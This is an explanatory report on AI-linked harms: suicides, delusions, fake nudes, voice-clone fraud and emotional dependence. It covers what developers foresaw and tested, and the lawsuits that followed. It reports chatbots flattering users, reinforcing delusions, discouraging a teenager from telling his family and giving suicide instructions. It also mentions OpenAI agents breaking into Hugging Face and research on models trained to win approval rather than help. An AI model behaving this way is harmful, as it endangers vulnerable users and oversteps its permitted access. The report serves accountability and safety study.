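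A/B tests on the public don't usually exclude people in crisis. If OpenAI gave a new version to a random 1% of its 800 million weekly users, about 12,000 of them would be expressing suicidal plans or intent. They would face the new version's risks whether or not anyone was checking on them. The ethical objections to recruiting vulnerable people are good reasons to test on simulated users first, but they don't justify ignoring the vulnerable people already in an A/B test.

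### Would the tragedies have happened anyway?

Among a product's hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide or develop psychosis even if the product has no effect on them. In September 2025, Sam Altman roughly estimated that as many as 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then take their own lives (ConsumerAffairs, *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*). He based this on figures of around 15,000 suicides a week and about 10% of the world using ChatGPT (Madhyamam Online, *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users*).

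The calculation assumes that ChatGPT users have the same suicide rate as everyone else. It also assumes that all the users who died had discussed suicide with the chatbot, which is unlikely. The 1,500 is better understood as the number of users who would die by suicide each week if ChatGPT made no difference.

Reported cases are far too few to show that the suicide rate among ChatGPT users has risen. Digital Trends, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. On Altman's assumptions, about 78,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect.

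But the large background figure could also hide a real effect. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause 15 more deaths a week. A weekly total of 1,500 would commonly move up or down by about 40 through chance alone, so the extra deaths would not stand out, and neither would the lives saved if ChatGPT reduced the risk by 1%.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to infer a cause from a list of tragedies, but it does not show that the product is safe. A chatbot reply that encourages suicide is unacceptable whether or not it changed what the person did, and a tester can recognise such a reply without knowing the suicide rate.

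To find out whether chatbots cause harm, researchers need to know how often the same thing happens to similar people who don't use them. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, for example, describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they added a control group of similar size.

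A developer could also decide in advance what increase in harm would be serious enough to act on. In *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938*, researchers testing a probiotic first estimated how often people in the general population had problems such as fever. They planned to stop the trial for a safety review if the risk to participants was more than twice as high.

A fair comparison would match chatbot users with non-users of the same age, sex, country and psychiatric history over the same period. Even then, people who are already becoming unwell may use chatbots more. Randomly assigning users to two versions avoids this problem, but only shows whether one version is worse than the other. In either case, researchers would need to know what happened to people after they closed the app. A hospital may record a psychotic episode without knowing about the chats, which are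 held by a company that doesn't know about the admission. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the public's lack of knowledge on deliberate secrecy by technology companies.

Existing surveys are a poor substitute for this comparison. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI's much smaller figure of 0.15% covers one week instead of a year, counts explicit plans or intent in chats instead of survey answers about thoughts, and includes users of all ages worldwide.

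To interpret the psychiatric records from Vanderbilt, researchers need to know how many people were using chatbots as well as how many became ill. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis appeared to be linked to chatbot use, 24 came to the hospital after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The records ran from December 2022 to April 2026, so about 16 would have come after the release if the cases had been spread evenly. The difference is consistent with GPT-4o having made things worse. But chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it, so recorded cases could have risen even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

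## Were these harms unforeseen, or foreseen and not tested?

A harm can reach users despite pre-release testing in four ways. It may have surprised everyone. Outsiders may have predicted it, but the developer paid no attention. Employees may have predicted it, but no one tested for it. Or testing may have revealed the problem, or a tester may have reported it, and managers released the product anyway.

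The difference matters in court. Tech Justice Law Project's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, a Canadian ChatGPT user, alleges that his delusions were a foreseeable consequence of OpenAI's decision to curtail safety testing. Under American negligence law, the test is generally whether a reasonable company would have anticipated that kind of harm, so Brooks may not need to show that anyone at OpenAI did.

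The best evidence that somebody foresaw a harm is a document written before the release, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by describing a 19th-century war to readers and telling only some of them who had won. Those readers judged that outcome more likely than the others did.

### Fake nudes

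The tech site Motherboard reported on face-swapped pornography in December 2017, and the press covered DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes from photos of clothed women, in 2019. Later that year, the security firm Deeptrace estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Anyone releasing an image generator in 2022 should have expected that people would want to make sexual pictures of women they knew.

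OpenAI prepared for misuse of its image generator DALL·E 2 before previewing it in April 2022. Its risk document had headings for explicit content and for harassment, bullying and exploitation, according to Year 2049's *DALL·E 2*. The company curated its training data and filtered prompts and uploaded pictures. It also tried to prevent the model from generating photorealistic faces of real people, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*. These measures seem to have worked. In late 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew knew of no clear case in which a user had got particularly offensive pictures from DALL·E 2 (*OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*).

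OpenAI could add safeguards only to its own version of the technology. In its risk document, it acknowledged that demonstrating the technology could motivate others to invest in something similar, according to a Vox article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Casper and colleagues thought OpenAI had given copycats far too little attention. Less than five months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a safety filter that users could switch off.

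Stable Diffusion's developers had also considered misuse. Their model card, a short description published with the model, listed impersonating people without their consent. *Undressed by a prompt* (The Decoder, 2022) quotes the card as also ruling out sexual content without the consent of the people "who might see it". That rule protects viewers but not a woman whose photograph somebody has altered.

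Soon after the release, the AI artist Denis Shiryaev used inpainting to undress a person in a photograph and warned of another DeepNude scandal. The Decoder reports that he found it easy. The developers could have tried the same thing a month earlier. They had foreseen the misuse and written a rule against it, but there is no public record that they tested how easily someone could break it.

When xAI added picture editing to Grok, it could also have copied a competitor's precaution. Three months earlier, OpenAI had launched a video generator that restricted uploads showing photorealistic people (*Sora 2 System Card*, 2025).

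### Cloned voices

Developers of voice-cloning software named fraud as a risk from the beginning. In 2017, the Canadian start-up Lyrebird warned on its website that people could use its technology to steal someone's identity. The fraud against the British energy firm followed in 2019. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote in their paper on VALL-E that the model could be used to impersonate people and fool voice-based identity checks. Microsoft did not release the model.

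*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey of possible harms led by researchers at DeepMind, came close to describing the distress scam. In its example, a criminal trains a model on someone's past messages, then imitates that person's style to ask a relative for money or personal details. The example involves written messages, but as in the distress scam, the criminal impersonates one family member to deceive another.

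Such concerns led OpenAI to change its release of Voice Engine, a tool it had developed in late 2022 that cloned a voice from a 15-second recording. At first the public could hear only preset voices. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says the company had hired professional actors for these. *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet* (Edwards, 2024) reports that OpenAI then planned to let developers sign up for a pilot in March 2024, but scaled it back after further thought about the ethics.

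A small group of partners kept access on the condition that they get the speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) argued that any broad release should also verify that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice and block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

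Anyone could test whether a product had those two safeguards. A year later, four of the six products that Consumer Reports examined had no technical check for consent. OpenAI's caution had not slowed the market. Entrepreneur noted that investors had valued ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, at $1.1 billion about a year after it launched a trial version.

### Companions

Concern about attachment to chatbots is almost as old as chatbots. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. He later wrote that brief contact with such a program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", by which he meant the belief that the program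 understood them, not psychosis.

OpenAI faced the question of emotional reliance on chatbots in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, because the companion app Replika was using its language model. The app grew more popular during the pandemic, and many users fell in love with their companions. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, some users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings.

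Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Employees then argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

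In 2025, when the harm to users was already public, Krueger said that some of it "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI has not published the memos, but her account rests on more than memory of a private worry, because she ran tests at the time and the debate led to a change of policy. That change, a ban on adult content, was narrower than her warning. Users could still come to depend on a chatbot that never mentions sex, and a launch test for emotional reliance was still years away.

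Less is known about what Character.AI's staff expected, because the company settled with Sewell Setzer's family before a trial could examine the question. Its two founders had co-written a Google paper, published in January 2022, which warned that people might attribute a personality to a chatbot and that this could make manipulation possible. They launched their app later that year. At the end of 2022, Laestadius and colleagues published an analysis of 582 posts by Replika users that found patterns of emotional dependence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes that study in its review.

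OpenAI had publicly described the problem by 2024. During early tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, people told the model things like "This is our last day together". The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) called these remarks apparently benign but acknowledged that a chatbot with a memory could create dependence, and that relationships with AI might reduce people's need for human contact. OpenAI promised further study. The card appeared after Sewell's death, so it doesn't show what anyone knew before then, but it came well before the ChatGPT crises of 2025.

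The same document shows that OpenAI knew how to follow people over time. To test whether the voice model could change political opinions, it surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked some of them again a week later. A conversation with the AI had 65% of the effect of a conversation with a human, and little of that effect remained at the follow-up. The company could have asked similar questions about attachment before the launch. It began a study with MIT that autumn, but as research and not as a condition of release.

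### Flattery and delusions

The April 2025 update is the clearest case of managers overruling a warning. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was wrong, but the company launched the update anyway. Researchers had also been describing the underlying problem for more than three years.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) compared a developer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell a good manager from a "sycophant", who does whatever pleases the child in the short term. In the same way, a model trained on human approval may learn to win approval instead of helping. That is close to what happened when OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up clicks. But Cotra was writing about much more powerful systems, and none of her examples involved a lonely or unwell person talking to a chatbot. They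 were a financial adviser that steers clients into Ponzi schemes, a biotechnology model that releases pathogens so it can cure them, and a journalism model that invents stories.

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a test of whether a model tailors its answers to the user's views. They gave a model a short biography of a user, such as a conservative from Texas, then asked it a question on which the user's opinion was easy to guess. On questions about philosophy and language research, their largest model agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. They published the questions, so any developer could have used them.

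In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested five chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and found that they praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. The researchers also examined human ratings used in training and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a person would prefer. So well before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had access to a published explanation of how training could make a chatbot flatter users, and to short tests for that behavior. Nobody has reported running those tests on the update, so it is unknown whether they would have flagged it.

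The link between flattery and delusion was less obvious. The best early warning came in August 2023 from Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who later led the Danish study of patient records. In *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he asked whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He suspected that the strangeness of talking to something that seems human, but plainly is not, would fuel these delusions. He correctly identified who was at risk, but he did not foresee the role of flattery or propose a test.

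Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the strange conversations users reported in March 2025 were behaviour the company had not seen before. It is believable that OpenAI had not seen people spend weeks developing a cosmic theory with ChatGPT. The defence is weaker for later cases. Brooks says his delusions began in May 2025, after OpenAI had publicly admitted the problem with its April update.

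### Warnings that came to little

Anyone who searches old documents for a harm that has since occurred will probably find it. The DeepMind survey reviewed 21 risks, so many that it would have seemed accurate in many possible futures. It labelled scams, addictive chatbots and disinformation each an "anticipated risk" that needed further analysis, so a developer who read it in 2021 would not have known which to test for first.

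Some prominent warnings proved badly timed or exaggerated. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released that version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In January 2024, with elections due in many countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That December, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. That figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers missed, and the calls that cloned Biden's voice did happen, but AI misinformation did not reach the predicted scale.

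A fairer way to judge a warning is by whether it described how the harm would happen and to whom, and gave a developer something to test.

| Warning | How it would happen | To whom | Something to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, 2019 | Yes | Women in ordinary photographs | Yes, the app was itself a demonstration |
| *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* on scams, 2021 | Partly, in writing instead of speech | Relatives and colleagues | No |
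| Krueger on Replika, 2020–21 | Yes | Emotionally vulnerable users | Yes, she ran tests |
| Cotra, 2021 | Yes | Clients and readers, not distressed users | No |
| Anthropic on sycophancy, 2022 | Yes | No particular group | Yes |
| Østergaard, 2023 | Partly | People prone to psychosis | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2024 | Partly | No particular group | No, only further study |

By this standard, the record is strongest for fake nudes and flattery and weakest for delusions. The warnings about GPT-2 and the 2024 elections also described how the harm would happen, so a specific prediction can still be wrong, but it is quick to check. Even if nine out of ten such warnings come to nothing, a developer who spends an afternoon on each will still find the one that is right.

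Failed warnings can also draw attention away from better ones. In 2022, Casper and colleagues observed that political action and research on deepfakes often focused on misinformation, while police told victims of fake pornography to go offline. They suggested that politicians cared more about the fakes most likely to hurt them.

### Why foresight did not become a test

One explanation is that developers put catastrophic misuse first. The framework OpenAI used for GPT-4o tracked cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and autonomous action. A "high" score in any of these would block release until the company had reduced the risk. The system card reports results from 172 hacking challenges and from experts and novices answering questions about biological threats. It covers emotional reliance in a separate section on societal effects, where no result could have delayed release.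 In April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the flattering update, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked categories.

This explanation fits the chatbot harms well, but not the image generator harms. OpenAI worked hard to block sexual images in 2022, and bioweapons research was not what kept Stability AI from dealing with nudity.

Another explanation is that there was no agreed way to measure the harm. In *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024) called human-like behaviour in AI understudied and asked for better tools to measure it. A researcher on the OpenAI and MIT study described the work as "going into the darkness". Psychiatric Times (2025) reported in August that there was still no systematic monitoring or research on chatbot harms. This overstated the gap, because the OpenAI and MIT study was already out.

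Imperfect measures did exist. In 2020, a group of medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied, "I think you should." *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reported an automated test of four chatbots, including GPT-4o, two months before the flattering update. All four validated the user in more than half of their messages. But developers had no threshold for how many validating messages were too many, and without one, a chatbot could not fail such a test.

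The families' lawyers favour commercial pressure as the explanation. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement, and quotes a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, wrote those words when he resigned in May 2024. Sam Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do. Leike was worried mainly about preparing for more powerful models, so his remark is evidence about OpenAI's priorities in general but weak evidence about emotional reliance.

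*Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that friendliness increases engagement and revenue, as it does on social media. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o after users protested is consistent with that, as is the "Code Orange" that the head of ChatGPT declared in October 2025, when he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. But OpenAI held back Voice Engine while a rival became worth over a billion dollars. Holding back a side product costs less than making the main one less appealing, which may be why OpenAI was cautious in one case and not in the other.

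Some people, including some in the Replika debate, thought users should decide for themselves how to use these systems. OpenAI returned to this view in October 2025, when it announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Days before Stable Diffusion's release, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, similarly told TechCrunch that critics were paternalistic and did not trust society.

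The argument has some force for an adult who knowingly chooses an AI partner, but none for a 14-year-old or for a woman whose photograph was altered without her consent. It is also about what to allow, so a developer could accept it completely and still test for dependence, if only to tell adults what they were choosing.

### What was new

Fake nudes already existed, but generative AI made them easier to make. Soon after Stable Diffusion's release, users could adapt it to a particular person with only three to five pictures and no programming. Voice cloning likewise made an old kind of fraud easier.

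People's attachment to AI companions has changed less than the companions' scale and memory. Weizenbaum's secretary used an experimental program in a university office. Replika's users chose an app that advertised friendship, so a safety team knew where to look for dependence. ChatGPT's users mostly came for help with work or homework, but some stayed to talk about their lives, so OpenAI could no longer assume that emotional reliance was limited to other companies' products.

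Delusions were a more unusual case because a chatbot can answer its believers, which the imagined machine of 1919 could not do. A developer can also change how a chatbot answers everyone at once. OpenAI's April update made a small change in tone that altered what a very large number of people heard about their own ideas.

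## Who noticed each harm first, and how long did recognition take?

Users noticed that ChatGPT had become too flattering within a day of the April 2025 update, but OpenAI did not introduce a test for delusions until October. Flattery was easier to spot because anyone could post a silly reply online for others to laugh at, while a user who believes that ChatGPT has shown him a secret of the universe doesn't see a problem to report.

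The table gives the earliest well-documented dates for each harm, though earlier examples may turn up. The figures in brackets show how long recognition took after the release that made the harm possible.

| Harm | Enabling release | First documented case | First press or research account | First official count or law | First dedicated test by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes | Face-swap model, December 2017 | December 2017 (none) | December 2017 (none) | Virginia law, July 2019 (19 months) | OpenAI's review of DALL·E 2, April 2022 (over 4 years) |
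| Cloned voices | Lyrebird, 2017 | Energy firm fraud, 2019 (2 years) | August 2019 (2 years) | US ruling on automated calls, February 2024 (7 years) | OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice mode, August 2024 (7 years) |
| Emotional reliance | Replika, 2017 | Replika users' posts, 2020 (3 years) | Study of Replika users, December 2022 (5 years) | California's SB 243, January 2026 (8 years) | OpenAI, October 2025 (8 years) |
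| Flattery in ChatGPT | GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | Users' complaints (1 day) | OpenAI's own account, 2 May 2025 (8 days) | None | OpenAI's scores for GPT-5, August 2025 (3 months) |
| Delusions | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Emails to OpenAI, March 2025 (10 months) | *Rolling Stone*, May 2025 (12 months) | None | OpenAI, October 2025 (17 months) |

Two of the developer tests only partly covered the relevant harm. OpenAI's broad review of DALL·E 2 covered explicit images but did not test whether the model could undress someone in a photograph. Its voice test checked whether GPT-4o would depart from its preset voices and imitate someone else, which is weak evidence about products sold for copying voices.

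### How the lag depends on the dates chosen

OpenAI's first test for delusions came almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, 17 months after GPT-4o, and about six months after the flattering update. All three figures are correct, so a critic of the company could quote the longest and a defender the shortest.

There is a good case for counting the delay in recognition from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Four of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis appeared to be linked to chatbots came to the hospital before GPT-4o existed. Staff had mentioned the chatbots in their notes, but researchers did not compile those notes until 2026. The "first documented case" can therefore mean the first to occur or the first that somebody recognised as part of a pattern, and for delusions these are at least ten months apart.

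People recognised the harm of fake nudes early, but not how large it would become. Some of the lags are negative if we count from a later starting point, the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, because reporters had described the harm and Virginia had made it a crime to share such images years before. Graphika's count of the nudification trade came 16 months after the release, and the EU's ban came more than four years after it.

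The lag for cloned voices is shorter if measured from January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened its trial version to the public. The US ruling on automated calls came 13 months later. The FBI did not count AI complaints separately until 2026, because an agency can only count a type of crime once it has a category for it.

The choice of end point matters more for emotional reliance. Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika in February 2023, almost three years before California's law took effect. The authority was enforcing general rules on personal data, so the table doesn't list its order as a law on companions, but an official body had clearly seen a problem by then.

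People recognize harms fastest when they happen in public. Grok's edited images of people undressed appeared under the original photographs on X, and xAI restricted the feature about two weeks after launching it. Harms in private conversations and phone calls take much longer to attract attention, even when they are worse.

### Victims and families

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the users said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked lieutenants to look into it. The emails were an early warning to the company, although the users who sent them thought they were sharing good news.

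Often someone else, usually a relative, recognises a person's delusion. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, in 2025 after someone close to him had a crisis involving a chatbot. The group can reach people who would never write to a technology company. But it hears only from people who have already blamed a chatbot and found the group online, so it misses those who live alone and have nobody to notice the change in them.

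Fake nudes also came to light through schools. In September 2023, mothers in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nudes of more than 20 local girls. Pupils had shared the pictures by phone, so somebody eventually told a parent. Schools are good at finding cases among classmates but find few others, because nobody at school sees a fake that a stranger makes and keeps to himself.

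Victims of voice-clone scams know they have lost money but may not know that the voice was synthetic. The person whose voice was copied may not hear about the scam. The public learned how the 2019 energy firm scam worked because the firm's insurer discussed it. Individual victims usually have no insurer to investigate, and they may be too embarrassed to tell their families.

Users of companion chatbots discuss their relationships openly on forums, where OpenAI's safety staff found the posts from distressed Replika users. However, someone who is happily dependent on a chatbot has little reason to describe that dependence as a problem.

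### Journalists

By November 2025, the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died. Reporters read chat logs, spoke to relatives and asked OpenAI's employees what the company had known, which a support group or a doctor generally can't do.

These figures do not show that 18% of such crises lead to hospitalization, because families are more likely to contact a newspaper about a death than about a less severe crisis, and editors are more likely to print the story. The Times also works mainly in English, so a crisis in Hindi or Portuguese would have been much less likely to reach it. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 11,000 times the number of cases the Times found. Most of those users may never have had a crisis that ChatGPT made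 worse, but newspaper reports cannot establish how many did.

The same person can also appear in several sources. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose story the Times told, also sued OpenAI and has worked with the Human Line Project. Adding up press reports, lawsuits and the support group's cases would count him three times.

A journalist was nevertheless quick to find a related problem. In 2023, two years before the emails to Altman, a Times columnist had a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which used OpenAI's technology, and the chatbot declared its love for him. The episode showed that a chatbot that behaves well in a short exchange can behave strangely in a long one. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode also started a discussion inside OpenAI about how models might manipulate people.

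### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, four months after their son's death. They allege defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. Adam had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions in its final messages.

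In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. The two accounts of what ChatGPT told him could both be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give dangerous instructions. The two sides disagree about what caused his death, and no court has ruled on that.

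After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This admission is stronger evidence of a general weakness than an allegation by the family would be, though it does not prove that the safeguards failed Adam.

A San Francisco court has grouped the Raine case with 11 others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the 12, based on the motion to combine them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four allege that ChatGPT's behaviour broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those four also alleges manslaughter. Brooks's case is also in the group, according to the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

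Coordination lets one judge handle questions that the cases share, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over. It doesn't mean the judge finds the claims convincing. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, compares the process to the mass lawsuits over medicines and social media.

A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 was also procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his sued in federal court, both claiming that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed as a duplicate. Judge Richard Seeborg refused because the chatbot's role in the killing and its role in the suicide, if any, are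 separate questions.

### The suit over a restored account

Another case concerns what a company should do once it has been warned. A woman who is suing anonymously says her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. ChatGPT allegedly told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". He also used it to write clinical-sounding reports that described her as disturbed, and sent them to her family, friends and clients.

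The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes a woman's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged a male user in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut his account. It alleges that a human reviewer restored the account the next day, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was stalking. In November, the woman reported him to OpenAI. She says the company called her report extremely serious but did nothing to restrict the account. Police arrested him in January 2026, and a court later found him unfit to stand trial.

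One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. If the facts are as she describes, the claim fits this case better than most chatbot cases, because OpenAI would have been warned about a specific man. She doesn't need to prove that the company should have predicted delusions in general.

The only ruling reported so far is temporary. On 13 April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account. A judge can grant such an order to prevent possible harm without deciding whether the complaint is true.

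### More private suits

Families and users have continued to sue. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of them, announced three new cases in October. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of conversations with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. The third case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with the chatbot. His lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause.

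Those are claims by one side, and a police inquiry can easily miss a teenager's private distress. But unlike in most of the other cases, Habib's father describes only a few conversations over three months. If he is right, a company looking for unusually heavy use would not have noticed his son.

Some lawsuits concern less familiar harms. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after gradually stopping her medicine. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the reduction and dismissed her symptoms. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026), the medical findings do not establish that the chatbot caused her death. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT should not replace medical care. The company removed GPT-4o, the model she had used, from ChatGPT the day after the estimated date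 of her death.

Survivors and families of victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

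### The states' suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over such harms. Its suit also names Sam Altman and relies on product liability and failure to warn, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot coached people to harm themselves or others, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and they describe its flattery and imitation of emotion as ways to keep people hooked. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that change how ChatGPT works, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*.

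The states' lawsuits are much closer to one set of evidence than to eight. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states use the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Much of the material comes from whistleblowers, earlier incidents and OpenAI's own admissions, so the suits are better evidence of how seriously states now take the problem than of how many people it has hurt.

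OpenAI said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). He has a point about the pattern of lawsuits, because the states themselves say ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, so it would attract the most complaints even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

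Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, calling ChatGPT addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon sued on 17 November and asked for at least $2.035 billion. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. He was responding to cases elsewhere in the country, so this suit, too, came after others had recognized the harm.

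Eleven states have sued over chatbot harms. That count excludes California's suit of 16 November, which concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability appeals to these plaintiffs because it can make a company responsible for a defect even if it was reasonably careful. But the doctrine generally covers products, such as cars and ladders, and not services, such as legal advice. A court therefore has to decide whether a chatbot is more like a product or a service.

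The best-known ruling comes from the case against Character.AI over Sewell Setzer's death, and lawyers disagree about what it decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court found that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of the claims. Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq say the court let the claims proceed but did not decide whether the chatbot was a product.

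The May 2025 order is closer to the first description, but narrower. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. A missing age check would count as a design defect. A flattering reply is harder to classify because the chatbot expresses it, but it also results from how the company trained the chatbot. The judge ruled before any evidence was presented, the case settled before trial, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

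OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. In the California cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in the Florida State litigation, the company argued that the chatbot can't be a product, much less a defective one. If judges agree, plaintiffs will lose some of their strongest claims, though they could still argue that OpenAI was negligent.

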